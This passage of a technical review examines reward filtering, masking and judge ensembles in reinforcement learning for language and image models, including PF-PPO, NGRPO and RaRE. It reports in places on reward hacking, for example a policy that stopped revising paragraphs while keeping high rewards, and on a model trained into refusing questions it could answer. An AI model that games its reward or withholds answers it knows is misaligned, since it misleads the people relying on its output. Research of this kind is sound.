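The filter used by Luo and colleagues computes the standard deviation of each group's CLIP scores. If this is below the 10th percentile of the standard deviations seen so far, the training program discards the group and samples a new one. Because the filter measures only how much the scores vary, it would discard a group of equally excellent pictures and keep a group of bad ones with varied scores. Luo and colleagues nevertheless describe it as removing low-quality samples.

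Show-o scored 0.53 on GenEval before training, 0.73 after training with the filter and 0.60 after training without it. The filter seems to account for 0.13 of the 0.20 gain, whereas Edit-R1's filter had almost no effect. One likely reason is that Mask-GRPO definitely divides by each group's standard deviation, so groups with nearly tied scores count as much as the others. CLIP is also a cruder scorer than a large vision-language judge, and Mask-GRPO replaces the groups it discards instead of training on a smaller batch.

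Still, the effect is surprisingly large for a rule that would discard only about a tenth of groups if their spread stayed the same during training, though it would discard more if the spread shrank. Luo and colleagues report only one score per setting. Other changes also removed much of the gain. For example, adding a penalty for drifting from the original model cut the score to 0.62. The components evidently depend on one another, so the filter's effect of 0.13 may not carry over to another recipe.

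### Exactly tied groups

Dropping exactly tied groups, by contrast, removes no misleading rewards. DAPO calls this dynamic sampling. Its benefit comes from refilling the batch, which gives each update more groups to learn from.

Suppose a batch has 100 groups and 60 are tied. The update is an average over all 100 groups, but only 40 contribute to it. Replacing the 60 tied groups with untied ones makes the average update 2.5 times as large. Random variation relative to the update's size falls by 37%, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of contributing groups. Replacing tied groups also keeps the number of untied groups the same in every batch. However, the policy must write answers for about 250 prompts instead of 100.

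Mroueh and colleagues use their lower bound on improvement to argue for masking tied groups. The bound stays finite when prompts whose rewards have a standard deviation σ of zero are left out. Without masking, the bound no longer guarantees improvement, but that does not show that training on tied groups does harm.

A step in their proof makes a better case for dropping near-tied groups. Leaving aside clipping and the small constant in the denominator, the amount a prompt contributes to GRPO's objective is

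(change in the prompt's expected reward) / σ

For a single prompt, raising the objective always raises the expected reward. Across prompts, dividing by σ gives more weight to those with a smaller σ. A reward gain of 0.01 on a prompt with σ = 0.01 adds 1 to the objective, while a loss of 0.1 on a prompt with σ = 0.5 subtracts only 0.2. An update that has both effects raises the objective but lowers the average reward, which can happen even if the judge makes no errors.

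In practice, masking applies to groups whose sampled scores are tied, which can happen even when σ is far from zero. If the policy solves a prompt 10% of the time, σ is 0.3, but 43% of groups of eight contain no right answer, so their scores are tied.

Mroueh and colleagues tested the mask on GSM8K with a model of half a billion parameters. Accuracy was unstable without the mask and peaked at 45%, while training with it was steadier and reached 50%. Part of this gain may have come from a weaker penalty for drifting from the reference model, rather than from the effect that the theory describes. That penalty is all that a tied group contributes to the update, and the mask removes it. The penalty was fairly strong, with a weight of 0.1, and ties were probably common because sampling at a temperature of 0.1 made answers to the same question very similar. The experiment did not test the effect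 of weakening the penalty separately.

### When every answer is wrong

Nan, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *NGRPO* that a group of wrong answers still contains information, because the policy could learn to try something else. Neither GRPO nor dynamic sampling uses this information, so if the policy fails every attempt at a problem, it can only improve on that problem by training on others.

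NGRPO adds an imaginary answer with the highest possible reward when it computes the group's mean and standard deviation. For a group of eight wrong answers, the calculation then uses eight 0s and one 1. The mean is 0.11, the standard deviation is 0.31, and each wrong answer gets an advantage of −0.35. In a group of G wrong answers, each gets −1/√G. A group with only right answers still has no effect, because the imaginary reward equals the real ones.

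The imaginary answer also changes mixed groups. When one of eight answers is right, its advantage falls from +2.65 to +1.87, and each wrong answer's falls from −0.38 to −0.53. The advantages now sum to less than zero, which pushes the policy away from what it currently writes. To limit this, Nan and colleagues clip negative advantages more tightly than positive ones. An earlier method, PSR-NSR, gives every wrong answer an advantage of −1 and every right one +0.1. One of Nan and colleagues' runs with fixed advantages of this kind collapsed.

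Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the MATH problems and tested with up to 256 attempts per problem. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on AIME 2025 and MATH-500.

| Method | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts | MATH-500, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.78 | 46.67 | 76.91 |
| GRPO | 9.99 | 53.33 | 76.17 |
| DAPO | 10.04 | 53.33 | 76.00 |
| NGRPO | 10.90 | 60.00 | 76.73 |

The gain with 256 attempts fits the claim that NGRPO explores more, but it amounts to only two problems. NGRPO solved 18 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, while GRPO and DAPO each solved 16. With one attempt, the differences are about one point or less, and plain PPO did slightly better on MATH-500. NGRPO looks promising, but these results don't show that dropping failed groups hurts performance much.

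NGRPO also depends more heavily on an accurate verifier. With an inactive wrong key, which is harmless under GRPO, NGRPO would give every answer to the question a negative advantage, including the correct ones, on each pass through the data. The same would happen when the verifier can't parse an unusual answer format or the length limit cuts off every rollout. Nan and colleagues trained on MATH, where keys are mostly reliable, so their results provide little evidence about how NGRPO performs on noisier data.

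### Choosing prompts for their variance

Some methods go beyond dropping ties and look for groups with a large spread of scores. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) does this for tasks that have a reference answer but no reliable checker, such as revising a paragraph of a scientific paper in response to reviewers. Its reward is based on the probability the model gives each token of the reference answer after writing its own reasoning. The reasoning noticeably affects the probability of only about 2–3% of these tokens.

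One filter, applied before training, samples several rollouts for each prompt and measures how much each reference token's probability varies between them. It averages the standard deviations of the top 10% of tokens, ranks the prompts by the result, and keeps roughly the top tenth plus some harder cases. This left 12.5% to 18% of the prompts in three datasets and 200 of 330 in a fourth.

Xu and colleagues say that training on the full, unfiltered data led to collapse. But in their main results, the unfiltered runs still did better than the untrained model, and adding the filter raised scores by only 1.3 to 3.7 points on the four datasets. On paragraph revision, for example, judges preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's 61.6% of the time without the filter and 63.7% with it. These scores are hard to reconcile with a collapse, unless they come from an earlier point in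 training.

Xu and colleagues describe another collapse, in which the policy stopped revising paragraphs but kept earning high rewards. They attribute it to normalisation, which still produced differences in reward among answers that had all failed. A variance filter may not catch such groups, since their scores can differ enough to pass. Xu and colleagues instead had the model check each group's answers against a short list of requirements and rejected the group if too few answers met them.

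In *Expand and Prune*, Ge, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated 24 images per prompt and noticed that most rewards lay close to the group's mean. They trained only on the subset of 12 images whose rewards had the largest variance, which come from the top and bottom of the range. The resulting model scored higher on PickScore, the reward model used in training, than one trained on all 24 images.

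To avoid finishing images that will be discarded, the full method predicts each image's final reward while the image is still forming. It starts with 48 images and cuts them to 24 and then 12 during generation. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it reached a PickScore of 24.01, against 23.32 for the standard method, and ran 1.26 times as fast. Three scorers that were not used as the reward also rated its images higher, which makes it less likely that the policy was only exploiting PickScore's errors.

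Selecting prompts for high score variance can still select noise, because the measured variance is the variance in true quality plus the variance of the scorer's errors (if the two are independent). A filter that ranks prompts by variance therefore favours both prompts whose outputs differ in quality and prompts on which the scorer is erratic. One set of scores isn't enough to distinguish the two, though disagreement between judges offers a clue.

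Xu and colleagues found a similar problem with individual tokens. When a token's probability is below 0.01, a negligible change in it can move its logarithm from −4 to −25, so a reward based on log-probabilities varies most on tokens that carry almost no information. They use plain probabilities instead, with lower and upper limits. They also found that overweighting the most variable tokens magnified noise.

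The same can happen with images. Suppose 24 images are equally good and their scores differ only because of normally distributed errors. Keeping the six highest-scoring and six lowest-scoring images raises the standard deviation of the scores by about a third. The group then looks more informative, although it now consists of the images with the largest errors.

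## Reward models that are more reliable at the extremes

Keeping only the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs is safer if those scores are also the most accurate. In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (2024), Zhang, Shen and colleagues argue that learned reward models are most accurate at these extremes. Their method for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), called Policy Filtration for PPO (PF-PPO), appeared at ICML in 2025.

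To find out where a reward model can be trusted, they had a language model write ten programs for each of the 164 Python problems in HumanEval. They scored every program with the reward model, ran the tests, grouped programs with similar scores and calculated the share of correct programs in each group. They repeated the whole process nine times. The share of correct programs hardly changed between repetitions at high and low scores, but varied widely at middling scores. They found the same pattern on two other sets of programming problems and two sets of Chinese school maths problems. They attribute this to familiar solutions and obvious mistakes being easy to grade, while unusual approaches are hard.

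Sampling variation explains part of this pattern. If a proportion p of programs is correct, the proportion correct in a random sample of n programs has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a sample of 40, this is 0.08 when half of programs are correct and 0.03 when 95% are. A reward model that gives middling scores to programs with an even chance of being correct would therefore look unreliable at those scores, even though they would be accurate on average.

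Some extreme scores are also wrong. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the task was to write a fraction as a decimal. The reward model gave a high score to a wrong program that mixed up two valid approaches, and a low score to a correct program that packed several steps into one line.

### The filtering rules

PF-PPO samples five responses for each prompt, ranks them by reward and keeps two on average. PPO then trains the policy and the critic on the kept responses as if the policy had written only those. Zhang and colleagues compared these rules:

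- **Best-of-N** keeps only the top-ranked response.
- **Best-random** picks the top-ranked response half the time and one of the other four at random otherwise.
- **Best-worst** picks the top-ranked or the bottom-ranked response with equal probability.
- **Threshold rules** keep responses that score above a fixed value, either alone, with a random share of the rest, or with those below a second value.
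- **Power rules** pick responses with a probability proportional to |reward|ᵏ, where rewards run from −1 to 1 and k is 1, 2 or 3.

### Choosing a rule with R-squared

Training a policy under every rule is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues looked for a way to compare the rules beforehand. They apply each rule to responses from the untrained policy, group the kept responses by reward, and fit a straight line that predicts each group's actual score from its reward. The measure of fit is

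R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the mean actual score)

An R² of 1 means that the rewards predict the actual scores perfectly, and 0 means that they predict no better than the mean.

Suppose there are eight groups of responses, two at each of four reward levels:

| Reward | Actual scores of the two groups |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 and 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 and 0.5 |
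| 0.6 | 0.5 and 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 and 0.9 |

The best-fit line predicts an actual score equal to the reward, and each group's actual score is 0.1 away from that prediction. The squared errors add up to 0.08 and the squared differences from the mean to 0.48, which gives an R² of 0.83. If a rule keeps only the groups with rewards of 0.2 and 0.8, the sums become 0.04 and 0.40, and R² rises to 0.90. If it keeps only those with rewards of 0.6 and 0.8, the sums become 0.04 and 0.08, and R² falls to 0.50.

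The reward model in this example is equally accurate at every level, so R² changes only because the spread of the kept rewards changes. Zhang and colleagues' measurements follow the same order, with an R² of 0.952 for best-worst, 0.886 without a filter and 0.454 for best-of-N. A higher R² therefore doesn't prove that a filter has removed the less accurate rewards.

R² was still useful for identifying poor rules. It was lowest for best-of-N and for keeping only responses above a threshold (0.621), and these two rules had the lowest MBPP scores after training. It was less useful for choosing among the other rules. Best-random had the highest HumanEval score, but the paper reports its R² as 0.922 in one table and 0.841 in another, and the lower figure would rank it below using no filter. The method also requires actual scores for a sample of responses, which are easy to get for code with tests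 but not for open-ended writing.

### Results on code, maths and other tasks

For the coding experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on example solutions, then applied reinforcement learning. They tested it on HumanEval, MBPP and 160 LeetCode contest problems. PPO-S is ordinary PPO with one response per prompt. PPO-M samples five responses for each of a fifth as many prompts and trains on all of them, so comparing against it separates the effect of filtering responses from the effect of sampling several. BOND trains the policy to imitate its own best-of-N responses without reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

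| Method | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 74.2 | 70.8 | 15.2 |
| BOND | 80.8 | 75.2 | 30.0 |
| PPO-S | 78.1 | 73.8 | 25.2 |
| PPO-M | 80.2 | 75.0 | 29.8 |
| PF-PPO, best-of-N | 75.8 | 71.7 | 16.8 |
| PF-PPO, best-random | 82.9 | 75.9 | 33.0 |
| PF-PPO, best-worst | 82.4 | 76.2 | 30.4 |

The gains of 7.9%, 0.7% and 10.0% in the paper's abstract match relative improvements over Magicoder, an earlier model, on HumanEval and MBPP, and over BOND on LeetCode. PPO-M is a better baseline for judging the filter. Best-random scored 2.7, 0.9 and 3.2 points higher than PPO-M, a difference of three to five problems on each test. The table has one score per method, taken from the best of five passes through the data, so chance could account for much of the difference. The filter did save computation, because training used two responses per prompt instead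 of five.

In maths, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-7B with the best-random rule, which beat PPO-S by 2.1 points on Ape210K and 2.8 on CMATH, the two Chinese maths sets. They also trained a larger set of skills together, using a model called Doubao-25k. There, PF-PPO was more accurate than PPO-S by 1.7 points on instruction following, 2.3 on logic and 1.9 on knowledge questions, but hardly differed on code and science. Zhang and colleagues treat any change above half a point as significant, which is too low a threshold, since a score of about 50% on the 1,525 instruction-following questions has a standard error of 1.3 points. Neither experiment included PPO-M, so the gains may come partly from sampling several responses per prompt.

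### Cleaner rewards or stronger contrast?

PF-PPO could help because it removes unreliable rewards, or because the responses it keeps differ more in quality. Suppose five responses score 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the critic predicts 0.5. The scores differ from that prediction by 0.2 on average across all five responses, and by 0.4 across the best and worst. Keeping only those two doubles the average size of the advantage, and so strengthens the average update per response, even if every reward is correct. Dropping the middle three also removes little noise, because their advantages were small anyway.

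The maths experiments offer a partial test. Zhang and colleagues replaced the reward model with a program that compared each final answer with the key, which should make few errors at any score. PF-PPO still beat PPO-S by 1.7 points on Ape210K, nearly as large a gain as with the learned reward model, and by 0.4 on CMATH. Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, likewise found that keeping the highest- and lowest-scoring rollouts sped up training with rule-based rewards.

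Best-of-N barely improved on the starting model, even though it keeps the responses whose rewards should be most trustworthy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning also needs bad examples. The critic makes the problem worse because it learns to predict the reward of a best response. If that reward is 0.8, a top-ranked response scoring 0.7 gets a negative advantage, although it may be better than almost everything else the policy writes. BOND avoids this by imitating the best responses without subtracting a baseline.

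A larger reward gap between preferred and rejected responses doesn't always improve training. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of such responses. With 200 responses per prompt, they got better results when the rejected response was about two standard deviations below the mean reward than when it was the worst one. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing that response with one two standard deviations above the mean gave a win rate of 48.2% on a test of instruction following, about three points higher than pairing the best with the worst. When both responses came from above the mean, the win rate fell to 34.6%.

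PF-PPO and PPO-M reached similar reward-model scores on HumanEval, but PF-PPO's programs passed more tests. This suggests that filtering reduced reward hacking, and it is the strongest evidence for the cleaner-rewards explanation. However, nobody has compared the filters at equal contrast, so the effects of cleaner rewards and contrast remain hard to separate.

### When the highest scores are wrong

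A reward model may become less reliable as the policy's responses move away from those the reward model was trained on. Zhang and colleagues checked this by recalculating R² for policies from the start, middle and end of a standard training run. For best-worst, R² barely changed, at 0.952, 0.956 and 0.946. But those policies came from ordinary PPO, not from PF-PPO, which gives the top-ranked response half of the training instead of a fifth and so has more opportunity to exploit a mistake in that response's reward. R² on grouped responses can also stay high when a trick fools the reward model on only a few prompts.

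Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show why errors at the top are the most costly. Suppose training maximises reward minus β times a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The best possible policy then gives each response a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × exp(reward / β)

If rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the top tenth of responses by reward gets 63% of the probability and the bottom half gets less than 1%. With perfect rewards, the average true quality is 0.90. If the reward model swaps the rewards of the best and worst tenths, the average falls to 0.33. If it swaps the rewards of the worst tenth and the tenth just below the middle, the average changes by less than 0.002.

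*Chasing the Tail* also tested this with rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model uses to score responses. GPT-4.1 refined each rubric by looking for differences between two responses from either a strong model or a weaker one. Rubrics refined on the strong model's responses should be better at separating excellent responses from good ones. A policy trained with them won 26.5% of comparisons on health questions and 42.2% on finance, compared with 22.4% and 39.1% for a policy trained with the other rubrics. GPT-4.1 also judged the comparisons, which removes a mismatch between trainer and judge but makes the test less independent.

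How much the highest scores can be trusted depends on how large the errors can get. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) simulated scores as true quality plus an independent error, then selected the highest-scoring of up to 65,536 candidates. With normally distributed errors, the selected candidate's true quality kept rising as the number of candidates grew, but with errors from a Lévy distribution, which produces occasional enormous values, it was never much better than average. Picking the best of five is much weaker selection, but training repeats it in every round.

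The filter can also narrow what the policy learns. If unusual approaches tend to get middling scores, PF-PPO drops many of them, including correct ones. Zhang and colleagues report that PF-PPO produced shorter, more conventional programs than ordinary PPO. They present this as an advantage because such code is easier to read, but it could be a disadvantage on problems that need a new approach.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

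Even an accurate filter for wrong rewards might not help, because some wrong rewards do no damage. Shang and colleagues sort errors by their effect on the policy's true reward. The "best output" in the table is the one with the highest true reward.

| Error | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| High reward for a bad output | Its reward exceeds the best output's | Harmful, can cause reward hacking |
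| Middling reward for a bad output | Its reward is above the policy's average, and it is more likely than the best output | Harmful, can stall training |
| Wrong reward below the policy's initial average | The output is not the best one | Usually harmless |
| Wrong reward for a very unlikely output | It is unlikely at the start of training | Harmless for a limited time |
| Low reward for a mediocre output | It is more likely than the best output | Can be helpful |

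The helpful case follows from the growth rate given earlier, π(output) × A(output). Suppose the best answer has probability 1% and reward 1, a mediocre answer has probability 20% and reward 0.8, and many bad answers with reward −1 share the remaining probability. The average reward is −0.62, so the best answer's logit grows at 0.01 × 1.62 ≈ 0.016 and the mediocre answer's at 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284. The mediocre answer gains so much faster that the best one at first loses probability. If the scorer wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average reward drops to −0.98. The best answer's logit then grows at 0.020, while the mediocre answer's shrinks slightly.

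Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre answer can delay learning the best answer for arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes that the answers share no features, and learning the mediocre answer may not cause this delay if the two are similar. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that training on expected reward settles on an easy but suboptimal solution when one exists, and proposes giving more weight to reward levels that the policy rarely reaches.

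To test the idea on a language model, Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once (one instruction, for example, was to start the response with a verb). One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the stricter reward let it learn both. When the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked. In some exceptions, partial credit succeeded despite a large difference in difficulty and the stricter reward failed.

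They also used the categories to improve how developers evaluate reward models. The usual measure is the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the better response higher. Their version ignores a mistake if every worse response still scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using a separate reward model as the ground truth. The new measure was usually a better predictor of how much the language models improved, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The categories are therefore a poor basis for deciding automatically which rewards to trust.

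Masking every wrong reward would discard some useful training signal. Suppose the policy's average reward is 0, and a bad answer gets −1 when it should get −0.5. The reward is wrong, but it still makes the answer less likely, as it should. Masking the answer removes that effect and leaves fewer rollouts to learn from. A mask would help more if it targeted common outputs whose rewards are too high and above the policy's average. Wrongly low rewards for the best outputs also matter, because they suppress what the policy most needs to learn.

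PF-PPO selects by rank, so it can't make these distinctions. In the example with the mediocre answer, only about 5% of groups of five would contain the best answer. In most of the others, the mediocre answer would rank first, and the filter would reinforce it more strongly than ordinary PPO does.

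## Judges that disagree

PF-PPO uses a reward's rank to estimate whether the reward is reliable. A second judge gives more direct evidence, because if two judges score the same answer very differently, at least one of them is wrong. This is most useful for open-ended tasks such as medical advice, which have no answer key.

On these tasks, the reward often comes from a rubric written for one question. A rubric for a question about chest pain might require the answer to recommend calling an ambulance. The judge reads the question, the answer and the rubric, then either gives the answer one overall rating or marks each criterion separately. If it marks them separately, a program adds up the weights of the criteria met.

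### The choice of judge

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medical questions with five judges, which all used the same rubrics and gave overall ratings. The table shows the trained models' scores on the 3,931 English prompts in HealthBench, a test of health advice with its own rubrics.

| Training judge | HealthBench score |
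|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.257 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.296 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0.309 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |

Training with the best judge, GPT-4o-mini, raised the score by 8.2 points, more than twice as much as training with the worst. But GPT-4o-mini also graded the test, which favours a model trained on its judgements. When Liu and colleagues regraded the same answers with GLM-5.3-Flash, a judge from another developer, the score of the model trained with GPT-4o-mini fell to 0.308, while that of the model trained with DeepSeek fell only to 0.332.

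Some of the differences arise because some judges score long answers higher. The untrained model's answers averaged 1,610 characters, while those of the model trained with gpt-oss-120b averaged 4,742. On a sample of 1,000 prompts with answers limited to 1,024 tokens, the model trained with gpt-oss-120b scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266. Adding a length penalty to training with GPT-4o-mini kept answers short and raised the score on this sample from 0.296 to 0.314.

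The judges also had different strengths, which gave Liu and colleagues a reason to combine them. Training with DeepSeek helped more with communication and emergency referrals, for example, while training with GPT-4o-mini helped more with complex responses and expressing uncertainty.

### Combining two ratings

Their method, Rubrics as Rewards with Ensembles (RaRE), asks each of two judges to rate an answer from 1 to 5. Like Edit-R1, it reads the probabilities that the judge assigns to the possible ratings instead of using only the one the judge writes. If p(k) is the probability of rating k, then the judge's expected rating E, its variance V and its confidence c are

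E = Σ k × p(k)

V = Σ (k − E)² × p(k)

c = 1 / (1 + V)

A judge that puts all its probability on one rating has a confidence of 1. One that divides it equally between 1 and 5 has a variance of 4 and a confidence of 0.2. The reward is the average of the two expected ratings, weighted by confidence and divided by 5:

reward = (c₁E₁ + c₂E₂) / (5 × (c₁ + c₂))

Suppose the first judge assigns 90% to a rating of 4 and 10% to 5. Its expected rating is 4.1, its variance is 0.09 and its confidence is 0.92. The second judge assigns 50% each to 2 and 4, so its expected rating is 3, its variance is 1 and its confidence is 0.5. The reward is 0.74, slightly above the 0.71 from a plain average, because the first judge is more certain.

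This weighting only captures each judge's doubt about its own rating. Two judges can each be certain and still contradict each other, so RaRE also measures the gap between them:

D = (higher expected rating − lower expected rating) / 4

D runs from 0 to 1. In the medical runs, RaRE masks an answer if D exceeds 0.30, meaning the ratings are more than 1.2 apart. In the example, the ratings are 1.1 apart and D is 0.275, so RaRE does not mask the answer.

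### What happens to a masked group

RaRE masks an answer by replacing its reward with the average reward of the unmasked answers in its group. That reward then equals the group's mean, so the answer's advantage is zero.

Suppose the judges disagree about two of eight answers, and the other six have rewards of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.6, so both disputed answers also get 0.6. The squared differences from the mean add up to 0.10. For the six undisputed answers alone, the standard deviation would be √(0.10/6), or 0.129, and the best answer's advantage would be +1.55. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of all eight rewards, which is √(0.10/8), or 0.112, so the best answer's advantage rises to +1.79.

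The other advantages grow by the same factor, √(8/6), or about 15% (18% with the sample standard deviation), so the six remaining answers carry as much total weight as an unmasked group of eight. If the mask left only two answers, with rewards of 0.60 and 0.61, their advantages would be −2 and +2. Masking can therefore turn a group that the judges heavily disputed into a near-tied one, and normalisation then magnifies its small differences.

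This assumes that training divides by the group's standard deviation. Liu and colleagues list per-group standardisation among their settings, but also the training software's reward scaling as switched off. If nothing else in their code did the division, the remaining advantages would not grow.

### Results with and without the mask

Liu and colleagues tested the mask on two pairs of judges. They used confidence weighting for DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini. Gemini does not provide the probabilities that confidence weighting needs, so they averaged the written ratings for the pair of Gemini and DeepSeek. The table shows HealthBench scores.

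| Judges and reward | No mask | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence-weighted | 0.330 | 0.364 |

Without the mask, neither pair of judges beat its better member working alone, but with the mask both pairs beat all five single judges. When GLM-5.3-Flash does the grading, the first pair's score drops to 0.322, below the 0.332 for DeepSeek alone, while the second pair keeps its lead at 0.355. Training with the second pair also beat training with the more expensive GPT-4o, for about a quarter of the judge fees.

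Two other runs make the mask's contribution look less certain. In one, GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward, and DeepSeek's ratings only determined which answers to mask. This run isolates the mask's effect better than the main comparison does, and masking raised the score only from 0.339 to 0.342. In the other, the mask was applied to a plain average of the two judges' written ratings, and the score was 0.295, well below the score with either judge alone.

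Liu and colleagues tested RaRE on half of GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions whose answers can be marked right or wrong without a judge. Averaged over five training seeds, RaRE scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406. They report that the difference is not statistically significant. It amounts to less than one of the 99 questions in the test half.

### How much could be chance?

The HealthBench results show that the model trained with RaRE scored higher than those trained with single judges, but not that RaRE would produce a better model if training were repeated. The 95% interval for RaRE, 0.353 to 0.374, lies above the intervals for all the single judges. Liu and colleagues computed these intervals by resampling the test prompts, so the intervals do not measure variation between training runs. They do not say how many training runs they made for HealthBench, and each score appears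 to come from one.

They trained the Gemini and DeepSeek pair with four thresholds and tested on the sample of 1,000 prompts with short answers. The results suggest that performance varies a great deal between runs.

| Threshold for D | Answers masked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0% | 0.314 |
| 0.35 | 2% | 0.273 |
| 0.30 | 5% | 0.330 |
| 0.25 | 9% | 0.301 |
| 0.15 | 14% | 0.251 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a threshold of 0.30 is the best compromise, because a lower one discards too much signal and a higher one lets too many disputed answers through. That does not explain why masking 2% of answers, or about one of the 64 in each step, lowered the score by four points compared with masking none.

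The thresholds 0.25 and 0.30 should have been equivalent. Gemini and DeepSeek gave whole-number ratings from 1 to 10, so D could only be a multiple of 1/9, and both thresholds mask answers whose ratings are at least three apart. The two runs still differed by 2.9 points and masked different shares of answers, presumably because the policies diverged during training. Since the same rule gave results almost three points apart, the mask's gains of 3.4 and 4.0 points could be largely luck.

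A comparison of confidence formulas supports the same conclusion. When Liu and colleagues weighted each judge by the probability of its most likely rating instead of by 1/(1 + V), the score fell from 0.336 to 0.214. In the earlier example, this change lowers one judge's weight from 0.92 to 0.9, leaves the other at 0.5, and changes the reward by about 0.001. The formulas differ more when a judge's probability is split between distant ratings, but a drop of 0.12 still seems too large for such a small change in the rewards.

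Some evidence favours a threshold of 0.30. It also did best with DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, where Liu and colleagues chose it on half of the HealthBench prompts and got almost the same score, 0.362, on the other half. The threshold therefore doesn't suit only the prompts used to choose it, but both halves tested the same trained model, so the result could still come from a lucky training run. Only repeated training could rule that out. Liu and colleagues did repeat training on GPQA, where masking 24% of answers raised the average validation score from 0.349 to 0.380.

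### What the judges disagree about

A mask works best if disagreement is a sign that neither rating can be trusted. But in the cases that Liu and colleagues examined, one judge was more lenient than the other. One rubric required the answer to state that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The policy generated an answer that said overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini scored this answer 4.99, and a DeepSeek judge scored it 1.96.

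The stricter judge had followed the rubric, so masking the answer prevents a mistaken reward but also cancels a deserved penalty. Across four runs, the mask removed about 25% of 25,600 answers. GPT-4o-mini, the more lenient judge, had given the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases, so the mask mostly removed answers that the stricter judge had marked down. RaRE compares the raw ratings, so it counts a constant difference in leniency as disagreement.

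Liu and colleagues warn that the mask could discard an answer in which one judge correctly identifies a safety problem that the other misses. Suppose that seven answers to a medical question each earn a reward of 0.9, and the eighth recommends a dangerous dose. One judge notices the danger and gives the answer 1, while the other gives it 5. Without the mask, if both judges are certain, the combined reward is 0.6, the same as a plain average, and the dangerous answer gets an advantage of −2.65. With the mask, its reward becomes 0.9, so all eight rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the group.

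To recover some signal from the masked answers, they also stored them and trained on them later, with weights based on how the policy had changed since. The scores were the same or slightly worse. The masked answers may have contained little useful information, or this may have been a poor way to extract it.

### When judges make the same mistake

Masking the answers on which judges disagree cannot remove errors that the judges share. Suppose two judges each misjudge 10% of answers. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of answers and are both wrong on 1%, so after masking, 1.2% of the remaining verdicts are wrong. But if each judge shares 80% of its errors with the other, they disagree on 4% of answers and are both wrong on 8%. Masking then reduces the error rate only from 10% to 8.3%.

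Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found a large overlap of this kind. They trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 otherwise, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. Across 814 runs, they compared grading by answer keys, by AI judges and by graders with deliberately placed errors.

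At its default setting, a judge accepted so many wrong answers that the policy never learned to abstain, so Yue and Vance made the judges stricter. In the harshest setting, each judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. The stricter judges rejected many correct answers, and mostly the same ones. On questions about the best-known subjects in the PopQA question set, 76–88% of the correct answers that each judge rejected were also rejected by at least two of the other three.

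The effect on training depended on the kind of error the judges made. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the policy memorised it for that question, but little of this carried over to new questions. When judges rejected correct answers to a recognisable kind of question, the effect did carry over. The judges tended to reject answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers of this kind in Llama's training data. After training, Llama answered "I don't know" to 98% of the questions about former capitals that it had answered correctly before, although none of these questions had appeared in training. It still answered almost all questions about present-day capitals.

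GRPO's normalisation gives such rejections a large effect. Suppose seven of eight rollouts contain the right capital and one is "I don't know". The refusal gets an advantage of −2.65 if the judge accepts the capital, but +2.65 if the judge rejects it, in which case each correct answer gets −0.38.

To check that these few verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance copied one judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on the 12 answers. Llama refused 31% of the former capitals in the test when the grader accepted all 12 answers, 85% when it rejected four, and 97% when it rejected all 12. With a more lenient grader, Llama refused 5% when the grader rejected none of the 12 and 90% when it rejected all of them. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama still got about 95% of the refused capitals right, so it had not forgotten them.

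A majority vote of five judges did not help. It rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the trained models refused 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. Yue and Vance did not test a disagreement mask, but their figures suggest that it would have failed too. For Llama, the four judges in the main comparison rejected 8, 9, 10 and 11 of the 12 answers, so any two of them must have rejected at least five of the same answers, and four rejections were enough to make Llama refuse most of the category.

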